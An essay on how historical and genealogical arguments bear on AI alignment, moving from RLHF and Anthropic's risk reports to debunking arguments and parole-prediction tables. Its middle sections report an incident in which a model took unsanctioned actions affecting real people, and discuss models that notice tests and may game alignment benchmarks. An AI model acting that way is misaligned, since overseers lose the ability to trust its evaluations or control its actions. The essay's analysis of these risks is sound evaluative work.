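# How histories of statistics, cybernetics and machine learning are used to criticise AI alignment

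## What alignment means today and what its historians study

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people intend or value, and the research field devoted to that effort. The field is young and borrowed most of its working ideas from older ones. It took prediction from statistics, preference from economics, and feedback from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948). Historians of science, critical theorists and some engineers have traced these borrowings, and many of them argue that assumptions from the older sciences still shape current claims about steering AI and sometimes undermine them.

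### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers which training adjusts. Engineers run the model over text that people have already written, and a loss function scores how bad its predictions were, given the tokens that actually followed. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero if p was 1, about 0.69 if p was one half, and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

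Training a model to predict text favours truth and helpfulness only to the extent that true or helpful text is easier to predict. The result is a model that continues documents. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook for engineers, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no further training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued through the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders to the weekday on which 2009 began.

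Engineers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, the best-known part of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model on examples until it can follow a user's instructions. Then they ask people to choose between answers, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score how good any output is with a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this last step the reward model replaces the human judges. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy for the true objective, and warns that the data used to train it are noisier than those for instruction-following.

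Developers no longer rely only on RLHF for post-training. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by checking them, for example by testing whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. The histories' objections to how RLHF handles human preference therefore do not automatically apply to a model trained on whether its code ran.

### Alignment, control and four claims

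In its broad sense, control means keeping a system's behaviour within chosen limits through design, training or outside supervision. Alignment is a form of control in this sense, since it uses training to limit behaviour. Safety researchers often use the word more narrowly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list "AI control" beside alignment as a separate kind of intervention and describe it as constraining harmful behaviours. In this narrow sense, an aligned system would do what its developers intended even when unmonitored, while a control measure, such as a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions or a sealed-off computing environment, should work even if the system's goals are wrong. Critics of alignment usually have the broad sense in mind and engineers who answer them often have the narrow one, so they can misunderstand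 each other.

Four claims recur in the technical work. One is that somebody can specify a goal for a machine. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers typically attribute failure to a mis-specified objective. This diagnosis presumes that a correct specification exists. RLHF depends less on this claim. According to Lambert, the method arose for problems that are hard to specify, since people often cannot express what they prefer. Engineers therefore collect people's judgements and train a reward model to infer the goal from them.

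That makes another claim more important, that preferences can be measured. For this to be true, a person's choice between two answers has to reveal something stable enough to express as a number, and many people's choices have to fit on one scale. The claim that feedback can steer behaviour is easier to defend, at least in its modest form. Comparing Llama's ramble with an ordinary chatbot's reply shows that post-training changes what a model does. It is much less clear whether the steering extends to situations that nobody scored. Developers try to find out by testing, which relies on the last claim, that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

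### A low rating and the reasons for it

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2 with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company rated the risk from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card (the technical document published with a release), Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed, but described marginal ratings under Anthropic's safety policy as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement.

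Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one case from that summer, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

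Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives several independent reasons for the rating. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. On alignment, it argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, based on evidence that includes experience with earlier models and a battery of tests. On control in the narrow sense, it argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch or limit much of the harm if something had gone wrong.

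The second document is a review of that argument by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, rather than on confidence in the alignment training or the safeguards. This makes their agreement much less reassuring than it sounds, because a rating that depends on what models cannot do gets weaker as they improve. The review also covered models older than Mythos 5.2, so its conclusion does not automatically apply in November. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of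 their conclusions.

A review by METR (2026) in May set a precedent for accepting a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The reviewers found that a survey of model use, which the argument relied on, had too few respondents to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but they agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of what the model could do.

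A model may notice that it is being tested, which is a problem for tests of alignment but mostly not for tests of capability. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) goes through the figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. cheema could not find a useful estimate of the effect on the model's behaviour. The suspicion is harmless if a model behaves the same either way, but if it behaves better when it suspects a test, the results make it look more aligned than it is. The percentage alone cannot show which is the case. Cotra (2026), in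 *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

Evaluators have already shown, without using history, that there is some reason to doubt that tests predict conduct. A historian who wants to add something has to do more than repeat that doubt. They could, for example, explain why researchers expected a score to represent a disposition, or why they framed the problem in terms of scores.

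### Who writes the histories

Historians of science dispute the usual story of AI's origins, in which Alan Turing invented it in 1950 or a group of researchers invented it at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, sets out to replace such origin myths with "plural genealogies". A genealogy is a history that aims to change how we judge a thing, usually by showing its mixed or forgotten origins. The issue's editors ask which histories make it sensible to use the one name "AI" for programs that manipulated symbols, databases of if–then rules and today's neural networks, which have little in common technically. They answer that management connects these techniques, and they place AI in a "Management Age" that runs from the 1500s to the present.

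The breadth of this history is a strength because it brings in clerks, colonial officials and defence contractors whom the Dartmouth story leaves out. But five centuries of administration include much besides AI, so the history will need to be narrowed considerably before anyone can use it to identify what is wrong with a reward model. The editors acknowledge another difficulty, which is that historians also use terms like "networks" and "systems" and so share some of their vocabulary with the field they study.

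Engineers who write about the history of their own field tend to ask where a tool came from, what problem it first solved, and what its users have to assume. Lambert's manual, for example, discusses how RLHF drew together economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering a system to best meet a chosen objective). He includes this history among chapters on training algorithms because he thinks practitioners should know it. Histories of this kind are usually the most exact about how tools work, but *An introduction to the history of AI* criticises their narrow focus, since many early ones covered only a small elite of Western academics.

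Critical theorists, who study how ideas and institutions sustain power, use the past as evidence in arguments about the present. Luke Stark, a media scholar in the same journal issue, links phrenology and physiognomy, the discredited practices of reading character from skulls and faces, to the way machine learning draws conclusions from correlations. Some historians argue this way too. Jonnie Penn, for example, compares AI's claim on the mind to *terra nullius*, the doctrine by which colonisers declared inhabited land to be nobody's. Penn offers the comparison as a heuristic, which is the right way to take it, because a parallel between two practices can be illuminating even if neither descended from the other.

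### Methods, framing and institutions

These writers often criticise different things under the name of alignment, and evidence for one criticism may not support another.

Some critics object to alignment's methods. They argue that a reward model fails to capture what people prefer, or that a test fails to predict what a system will do. An experiment might show whether they are right, and a better method would answer their objections. METR's reviews and cheema's post contain objections of this kind.

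One objection to the framing would remain even if a method made systems follow their objectives perfectly. Roytburg and Miller write that safety research treats alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics, the neighbouring field concerned with fairness and present harms, treats it as a problem of justice. From the second point of view, the main question is whose values and interests an objective represents, and building a system that follows it faithfully does not answer that question. Roytburg and Miller also record a reply from the engineering side, that "justice" and "inclusivity" give a person building a model very little to implement.

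They also tried to measure how far apart the two camps are. They gathered 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keyword, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. This figure probably exaggerates the distance in ideas, because it measures co-authorship and excludes preprints, and just over half of the authors with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) had published work that matched both sets of keywords.

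Finally, some objections concern the people and institutions behind alignment: who pays for the research, which movements shaped it, and who gets to check the results. Roytburg and Miller trace the heavy influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to preventing human extinction. The *BJHS Themes* editors point further back, to the American defence money that supported early AI. Facts like these bear most directly on trust. Anthropic's right to veto the METR review is a reason to ask for different terms next time, as the reviewers expect, but it does not settle whether the models were too limited to do catastrophic harm.

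## How the history of an idea can count against it

Learning who stands behind a claim, or where it came from, can lower our trust in it without showing that it is false. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint their gods as horses, implying that the Greeks gave their gods human form only because they were human themselves. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, points out that the gods could look like people even if this is right. Most readers still feel that the explanation damages the Greeks' belief. She calls this feeling "genealogical anxiety", the worry that the causes of our beliefs, values or concepts will undermine them once we know what they are. Critics who trace AI alignment to older sciences often provoke this anxiety, but that alone is not an argument against alignment.

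### What makes a history a genealogy

An ordinary history of an idea explains how people came to have it. A genealogy does this too, and adds the claim that the explanation should make us trust the idea less, trust it more, or stop taking it for granted. Two historians can agree on every date and document and still disagree about that claim.

The best-known account of the method is *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (Foucault, 1977), an essay first published in French in 1971. Its author, the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, took the term "genealogy" from Friedrich Nietzsche, who had traced Christian values to the resentment of slaves, the collection of debts through pain and the ambitions of priests. Foucault contrasts genealogy with the search for an origin, a single moment at which a thing already had its true nature. People who look for such a moment assume that the thing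 has an essence, which later history merely developed or corrupted. According to Foucault, a patient historian usually finds "disparity" instead, a mix of unlike things that only later came to look like one thing.

Foucault proposes studying descent and emergence. Descent covers the many sources of a present idea, including accidents, reversals and "faulty calculations". Emergence is the conflict in which the idea first appeared, and Foucault warns against assuming that it had its present purpose from the beginning. For example, the eye served hunting and warfare before it served contemplation, and people have punished each other for revenge, to compensate a victim and to create fear. He thinks the philosopher Paul Rée was wrong to explain the whole history of morality through usefulness, as if words had always kept their meaning. Rée's mistake would be easy to repeat with AI, because several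 sciences have used the words "learning", "feedback" and "intelligence". A historian who finds one of these words in a 1940s laboratory and again in a current training manual still has to show that it refers to the same idea.

Foucault also denies that genealogy has to show that the past "continues secretly to animate the present". Much historical criticism of AI does have to show this, because it claims that an old assumption still shapes present systems. The claim may be right in a given case, but it needs evidence about those systems. *An introduction to the history of AI*, which calls the issue it introduces a genealogy in Foucault's sense, needs such evidence when it asserts continuities between centuries of management and machine learning.

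### Debunking, vindicating and problematising

A debunking genealogy is meant to lower our confidence in a belief by showing that an unreliable process produced it. Ratcliffe's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Out of the Fly-Bottle* (2025), gives the example of evolutionary arguments about morality. Natural selection favoured moral intuitions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and on this view it would have favoured them whether or not they were true.

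A vindicating genealogy is meant to support an idea by explaining how it arose. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined small groups of people with a few basic needs to communicate and cooperate. He argued that they would come to value accuracy (taking care to get things right) and sincerity (saying what one believes). Since every human society has those needs, we have a reason to keep valuing both. The story is partly invented, but this matters less than it might seem because Williams wanted to show what the values do for us. Matthieu Queloz, whom Ratcliffe cites alongside Williams, also looks for the needs that our ideas meet.

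In *Two uses of genealogy*, Koopman (2009) doubts that Williams succeeded in vindicating truthfulness. Someone could accept Williams's whole story and still ask why it gives truthfulness any value now, let alone the intrinsic value he wanted to defend. Ratcliffe replies that Williams relied on what truthfulness contributes to ends we already endorse. This is a fair defence, but it makes the vindication depend on our still having the need that truthfulness served. Engineers also tell small vindicating genealogies, such as Lambert's account of RLHF as a response to goals that people could not write down. That account supports the method only for tasks where the goal is still difficult to write down.

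Koopman contrasts both uses with Foucault's, which he calls problematising. Here the historian takes something that people treat as given, such as the prison or the modern idea of sexuality, and opens it to question. The history alone does not settle whether to keep it or get rid of it.

One book can belong to more than one type. Koopman reads Nietzsche as trying to subvert Christian morality. Srinivasan thinks Nietzsche cared less about whether moral beliefs are true than about their effect, which Nietzsche thought was to hold back exceptional people. Ratcliffe finds in Nietzsche both a debunking argument and an attempt to make readers give up sorting actions into good and evil altogether.

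### The debunking argument

Set out in steps, the debunking argument runs:

1. People hold a certain belief because of a certain process.
2. That process does not track the truth of the matter.
3. They have no independent support for the belief.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce used an imaginary pill to illustrate how the history of an idea can count against it, in a 2006 passage that Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In his example, a person has always believed that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, then discovers that years ago someone slipped them a pill that causes exactly this belief. Another pill causes the belief that he won. Joyce says that the discovery does not show the belief to be false but is enough to put it "on the dubious list".

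Napoleon did lose, so the pill produced a true belief. But the belief is unjustified if the person has no other evidence for it, because the pill would have produced the same belief if Napoleon had won. If the person then looks the battle up in an encyclopedia, the third premise is no longer true and the belief becomes justified, although its origin has not changed.

A belief that began with a dream can still become justified. Suppose that a chemist dreams of a snake biting its own tail and wakes up with the idea that a certain molecule is a ring. (August Kekulé told a story like this about benzene.) Dreams are no more reliable about the structure of molecules than pills are about battles, so at first the chemist has only a guess. After experiments that would have had different results if the molecule were a chain, the chemist has a justified belief. The chemist now believes in the ring because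 of the experiments, even though the idea came from the dream. The "because" in the first premise therefore has to refer to what sustains a belief now. Engineers may have taken an idea from an older science and kept it because it passed their tests, or they may have kept it because nobody tested it. Readers can't tell which happened from a history that covers only the borrowing.

The second premise is hard to state well. Sinclair begins with a weak reading, on which a process fails to track the truth if we can explain the belief without assuming that it is true. This reading would rule out too many justified beliefs. We can justifiably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why we believe it. Likewise, we could explain a householder's belief that the water in the pipes has frozen by talking only about H₂O, but this wouldn't undermine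 the belief, because water is H₂O.

On a stronger reading, the person would have held the belief even if it had been false. This is true of the pill example, but it does not follow from the weak reading, so a debunker has to argue for it separately. Sinclair adds that the stronger reading cannot be a general test of justification, because people sometimes have good reasons for false beliefs.

A historian of AI has to show much more to meet the stronger reading than the weak one. Suppose military funding explains why a laboratory pursued a certain method, and the explanation never mentions whether the method worked. That explanation meets only the weak reading. To meet the stronger one, the historian would have to show that the laboratory would have kept believing in the method even if it had failed, perhaps by finding that researchers ignored bad results. The funders' motives do not settle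 this, because a process can serve another purpose and still track the truth. Sinclair's example is our ability to judge where boulders are. It evolved because it helped our ancestors, and it helped them partly because it was accurate.

*Vindicating reasons*, a paper on Williams's method, raises a doubt about the third premise. Some good reasons for a belief or value may be available only to people who already hold it, so a debunker who accepts only independent support may be asking too much. This is a serious problem for debunking beliefs about what is worth valuing, but a much smaller one for debunking the claim that a reward model predicts which answers people prefer, since a sceptic can compare the predictions with people's choices.

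Joyce also had a version of the pill that is closer to what historians say about alignment. Critics had objected that evolution explains at most why we have moral concepts, not why we make particular moral judgements. Sinclair reports that Joyce replied with a "concept pill", which makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon, while random triggers in their surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs are suspect too. Historians of alignment likewise tend to trace terms such as "preference" or "control" rather than a single claim. But the comparison works only if the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon. Someone who got the concept from a pill and then read dispatches from the battlefield would have beliefs that responded to evidence. Similarly, researchers who inherited the concept of a reward can still observe what a model does when they change the reward.

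### The genetic fallacy

The obvious objection to all such arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Srinivasan explains that they used it partly for the assumption that the history of a science could replace a logical analysis of its structure. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how somebody arrived at a theory, such as the chemist's dream, and the context of justification, which covers the reasons for believing it, such as the experiments.

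Reichenbach was writing in Istanbul, after losing his post in Berlin in 1933. He seems to have drawn the distinction partly to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. His case is a warning against judging a theory by its origins, and it is relevant to the later dispute over whether eugenics is part of alignment's history.

Debunkers have a good reply, which is to make the weaker claim that an idea's history can remove the reason for believing it. Ratcliffe describes a person who believes a plane is passing overhead, then learns that someone put a hallucinogenic drug in their coffee. There may well be a plane, but the person has lost their reason for thinking so. Ratcliffe also quotes the philosopher Hanno Sauer, who similarly says that debunking arguments move the burden of proof around.

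A second reply is that beliefs are sometimes reasonable because of their origins. If the person formed the belief because they heard engine noise, then on causal theories of knowledge this history justifies it. If a good causal history can support a belief, it would be strange for a bad one never to weaken it. In odd cases, an origin can even settle whether a belief is true. Srinivasan mentions a belief acquired from an all-knowing deity who always lies, which would have to be false.

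Koopman takes the sensible view that history can be relevant to whether a practice is justified but usually cannot decide it alone. The objection therefore succeeds against critics who conclude that an idea is false just because of its source. Critics who have shown that a belief rests only on an unreliable process still need an answer.

### The critic's own history

The self-defeat objection is harder to answer. If a contingent history is enough to discredit an idea, it should discredit the critic's ideas too. Srinivasan applies this to the principles that debunkers rely on. A popular one is that knowledge has to be "safe", meaning that the way a person formed the belief could not easily have led to error. She observes that philosophers are much more likely to accept this principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If moral beliefs are suspect because upbringing shaped them, the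 safety principle is suspect for the same reason. The objection shows that such a sweeping debunker cannot give anyone a reason to agree, though it does not prove the debunker wrong. Srinivasan develops it at greater length in *The Archimedean Urge* (2015).

She adds that the two sides may disagree about which process produced a belief. A critic might tell her that her feminism is the product of a left-wing education. She would answer that it comes from reflecting on women's experiences, including her own. Choosing between these descriptions seems to require a view about whether feminism is correct, which was the question at issue. In disputes about AI, one side may likewise attribute faith in a technique to a training in economics, while the other attributes it to results. The historical record can help here, though, because it may show how researchers responded to unfavourable results.

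The objection also applies to historians, who share some of their vocabulary with AI research, as *An introduction to the history of AI* acknowledges. Foucault went further and wrote an unflattering genealogy of his own profession. He traced the scholar's devotion to facts back to the scribe and the lawyer, and linked the rise of history to a Europe in decline. He thought genealogy became possible only when history was "turned against its birth". That is a reasonable defence of the genealogist, but engineers can use it too. If critics can use history for purposes its founders would have disliked, engineers can do the same with statistics or feedback.

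Critics can best avoid undermining their own argument by narrowing what they criticise. A critic who argues that one particular measurement came from a process that ignored errors needs only ordinary historical evidence and standards of accuracy that engineers share.

Srinivasan's discussion of luck helps show where such criticism has the most force. William Paley, who died four years before Darwin was born, believed that nature showed intelligent design. We can say without arrogance that we are luckier than Paley to live after Darwin, because he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen the evidence. A Christian has much less reason to expect that evidence would convert a sincere Hindu. To claim that she was lucky enough to be raised with the truth, she has to rely on the very beliefs in dispute. Claims about whether a monitor catches harmful actions are mostly like Paley's case,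 since a test could change a doubter's mind, while claims about whose values a system ought to follow are more like the religious case. We should therefore be more troubled by genealogical criticism of alignment's goals than of its measured results.

### Criticism that calls nothing false

A problematising genealogy avoids much of this trouble because it targets the fixed points that determine what people can argue about, rather than a belief. Ratcliffe explains these points with a comparison from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that some things stand fast for us like the axis of a turning body, which is held in place only by the movement around it. For example, two engineers may disagree about whether a reward model scored an answer correctly, while neither questions the practice of scoring answers. A historian who recounts how scoring became normal contradicts neither engineer, and so does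 not commit the genetic fallacy.

The historian still has to show that people do take the arrangement for granted, that it came about through particular events which could have gone another way, and that it now makes something hard for people to ask or do. Many histories stop before this last step, and without it they don't count against the arrangement. Ratcliffe grew up in a liberal household and could easily have grown up in another kind, but does not think that this alone is a reason to revise anyone's view of liberalism.

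Several philosophers have tried to say what else such a history achieves. Lorenzini's *On possibilising genealogy* (2020) is one attempt. He argues that writers have mostly used genealogy to reassure people or make them anxious, and proposes using it to open up possibilities instead. Srinivasan uses "worldmaking" to mean changing the world by changing how people describe it. When campaigners replaced "prostitute" with "sex worker", for example, they made it natural to ask about labour rights.

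Srinivasan also defends histories that criticise an idea for its effects. The historian Samuel Moyn argued that talk of human rights, which spread in the 1970s, helped to make Western intervention look legitimate and drew attention away from inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one should not blame human rights for people's failure to realise them. Srinivasan answers that Moyn was explaining why talk of human rights succeeded, which was that it suited powerful people. She acknowledges that this kind of explanation needs a mechanism. Either somebody adopted the idea for its effects, or some process of selection favoured it. Anyone who says that alignment research "serves" the AI industry also needs to give a mechanism, and has to describe what the research does today, whatever its first sponsors wanted.

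Koopman holds that problematising a practice leaves the verdict on it open, so a historian can do it without taking sides. Ratcliffe disagrees, arguing that unsettling people's confidence in a practice is hardly neutral and that a genealogist who says anything definite has already accepted some standards of correctness. Ratcliffe also reports a complaint by feminist critics of Foucault that his histories supply no way to tell progress from backsliding. According to Amy Allen's review of Koopman's later book, *Genealogy as Critique*, his solution was to use genealogy to diagnose a problem and a separate, pragmatist kind of critical theory to suggest what to do about it. A reader persuaded by a problematising history of alignment would likewise need a further argument before preferring any particular alternative.

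### Questions for any historical critique

Readers can test a historical critique of alignment with four questions:

1. Is the descent documented? Good evidence includes citations, shared staff, funding records and reused equipment or code. A resemblance alone, such as Penn's parallel with *terra nullius*, cannot support a claim about inheritance.

2. Does the inherited feature survive in today's systems? Punishment kept its name while its purposes changed, and a technical term can do the same. The place to look is in current data, training methods and tests, and the answer may differ between RLHF and training with verifiable rewards.

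3. Does the feature bear on the claim? Someone who wants to debunk a claim has to show that the feature makes error likely. Someone who wants to problematise a practice has to show what it keeps people from asking or doing. A discreditable founder does neither without further argument.

4. Is there independent evidence? If there is, it should decide whether to believe the claim, however the idea arose. METR's review in May relied on evidence of this kind. If there is none, the people making the claim have to find some.

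## Statistical prediction and what it leaves out

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used prison files to predict which men would break the conditions of their parole, much as engineers now train language models on existing text. He used actuarial prediction, which means applying a fixed rule, based on the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, to forecast a new one. Life insurers already predicted deaths this way. Other researchers kept testing the method on new parolees into the 1950s, so there is good evidence of what it could do and where it failed.

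### Burgess's parole tables

In the mid-1920s, Illinois held over 7,000 prisoners, and its parole board spent two or three minutes with each man before deciding whether to release him (Harcourt 2003, *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*). The board's chairman asked Burgess and two legal scholars to study the system. Burgess collected the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons.

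Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains the scoring. Burgess sorted the men by 21 factors, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. Whenever the men in some category had violated parole less often than average, he gave each of them a point. He then added up each man's points and worked out what share of the men at each score had violated. His table for 1,000 men from the prison at Joliet runs as follows:

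| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The rates rise steadily as the scores fall, but the table is a much weaker guide to individual cases than this pattern suggests. Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan later proposed comparing the mistakes someone would make using a table with those they would make by predicting the same outcome for everyone. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so a person who predicted that everyone would succeed would be wrong 285 times. A person using the table would predict failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, because those were the only groups in which more than half failed. They would correctly identify 76 violators, wrongly predict failure for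 34 men, and miss the 209 violators with higher scores. That makes 243 mistakes, about 15% fewer. Ohlin and Duncan found an average reduction of 16% across 22 published tables.

Their measure is harsh because it treats a 2% risk and a 44% risk as the same prediction of success. A board could still use the difference to decide how closely to watch people.

The table may, however, overstate the method's accuracy. If Schuessler describes the scoring correctly, Burgess used the same men to decide which categories earned a point and to calculate the violation rates, so some of the pattern could be due to chance. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, say instead that Burgess counted factors experts had already judged favourable, which would make this problem negligible. Burgess's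 table heading refers to factors "above the average", which fits Schuessler's description better.

To be useful, a table had to work on men who left prison after it was made. In an early check on federal prisoners, violation rates rose steadily with predicted risk in the first sample but erratically in a second sample from the following six months. Illinois sociologists built a larger table in 1938 from 9,000 cases. When Michael Hakeem compared it with 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, they had violated less often than the table predicted at every level of risk. Schuessler remarked that the table described past cases but could not predict new ones. Ohlin found the same fault in a sample of 8,013 and corrected it by adjusting the table every year, using the newest parolees' first twelve months on parole. This made the predicted rates reasonably accurate again, although it did not guarantee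 fewer mistakes than making the same prediction for everyone.

### Clinical and statistical judgement

The obvious alternative to a table was to ask an expert. Psychologists call this clinical prediction, a forecast that an experienced person makes by judgement, without a formula. Three prison psychiatrists had also assessed Burgess's parolees. According to Grove and Meehl, they did slightly better than his scores at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In 1934, a researcher collected prisoners' hunches about one another. Schuessler reports that when others checked 110 of them around 1950, the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method. Neither had done much better than the blanket guess.

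The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found that the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all but one, and a later correction changed that one to a tie. In one study, counsellors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading test results, questionnaires and notes. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school marks did about as well as the counsellors for the women and better for the men.

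Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and found formal methods about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl report that, of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formal method, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy, and 8 favoured the clinicians. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% of forecasts correct. The clinicians usually had more information than the formula used, and never had less. Their training and experience made almost no difference.

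These studies test how people combine information, and experts may still be needed to supply it. For example, one formula for predicting the results of electroshock therapy combined 30 ratings, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The formula correctly predicted the outcome for 85% of the patients who did not improve, compared with 49% for the psychiatric staff. The studies also take for granted which outcome matters. They can show that a formula predicts parole violations better than a psychiatrist does, but not whether violations are what a parole board should care about.

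Two results from 2026 extend the comparison to modern AI, though neither repeats Meehl's exactly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial supports combining machine and expert. Grove and Meehl had dismissed talk of "using both" as a way to avoid the practical question of how to combine the evidence, but here the researchers specified a combination and tested it.

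*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The bots' success is evidence about AI's judgement more than about actuarial rules, because the bots do not look up rates in a fixed table. But it does answer one objection to machine prediction, that it works only on narrow, repetitive questions.

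### Harcourt's case against prediction

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that police and courts should stop using actuarial methods even where these predict well. He did not want them to go back to intuition. Shalizi explains in *Harcourt contra divinationem* that Harcourt thought going back would replace predictions the public can examine with ones it can't.

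His best argument concerns how people respond to being predicted. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 drivers belong to a minority, and that 10% of them carry drugs, against 5% of the other 800. The police can search 100 cars. If they choose at random, they will search about 20 minority drivers and 80 others, and find drugs about six times. They then switch to searching 80 minority drivers and 20 others. The minority drivers have few other ways to earn money, so their rate falls only to 9%. The other drivers notice that they are less likely to be searched, and their rate rises to 6%. The police now find drugs in about 8.4 of every 100 searches instead of 6, but the number of drivers carrying drugs has risen from 60 to 66.

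Whether this happens depends on the size of the groups and on how strongly each responds to policing (its elasticity). Shalizi points out that nobody knows these elasticities in the controversial cases, and concludes that there is no reason to think profiling helps there. For the same reason, critics cannot say that it does harm. Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, adds that police in the leading economic model of profiling aim to maximise successful searches, so the model's failure to minimise crime is a fault in that goal. This correction is fair and makes the example more relevant to AI, because people who train a model also have to choose a measurable goal and may choose the wrong one.

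Harcourt also describes a "ratchet effect". Police who search one group more will find more offenders in it, and if they treat their arrest records as a fair sample of all offenders, they will search that group even more next time. Barnes replies that police can break the ratchet by allowing for the bias or, better, by collecting an unbiased sample, which they could do by making some searches at random. The reply shows that using statistics need not create a ratchet, but a police force that never collects the unbiased sample will still have one.

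Finally, Harcourt thinks that prediction has changed what people mean by a just punishment. His 2003 article shows how American risk tools came to rely on fewer factors. By the end of the twentieth century, most looked mainly at the offence and the person's criminal record, and left out the family and neighbourhood circumstances that had mattered to earlier reformers. Judges then came to treat the record, which is easy to measure, as the main basis for a sentence. Barnes answers that good actuaries decide what is important before asking what they can measure, and that overusing a prediction is a failure of human judgement. That may be so, but the failure is easier to commit when only one consideration comes with a number. Sapir, in *Against Prevention?*, argues that Harcourt's argument counts equally against clinical predictions, since a judge who guesses at future crimes also punishes people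 for something other than what they did.

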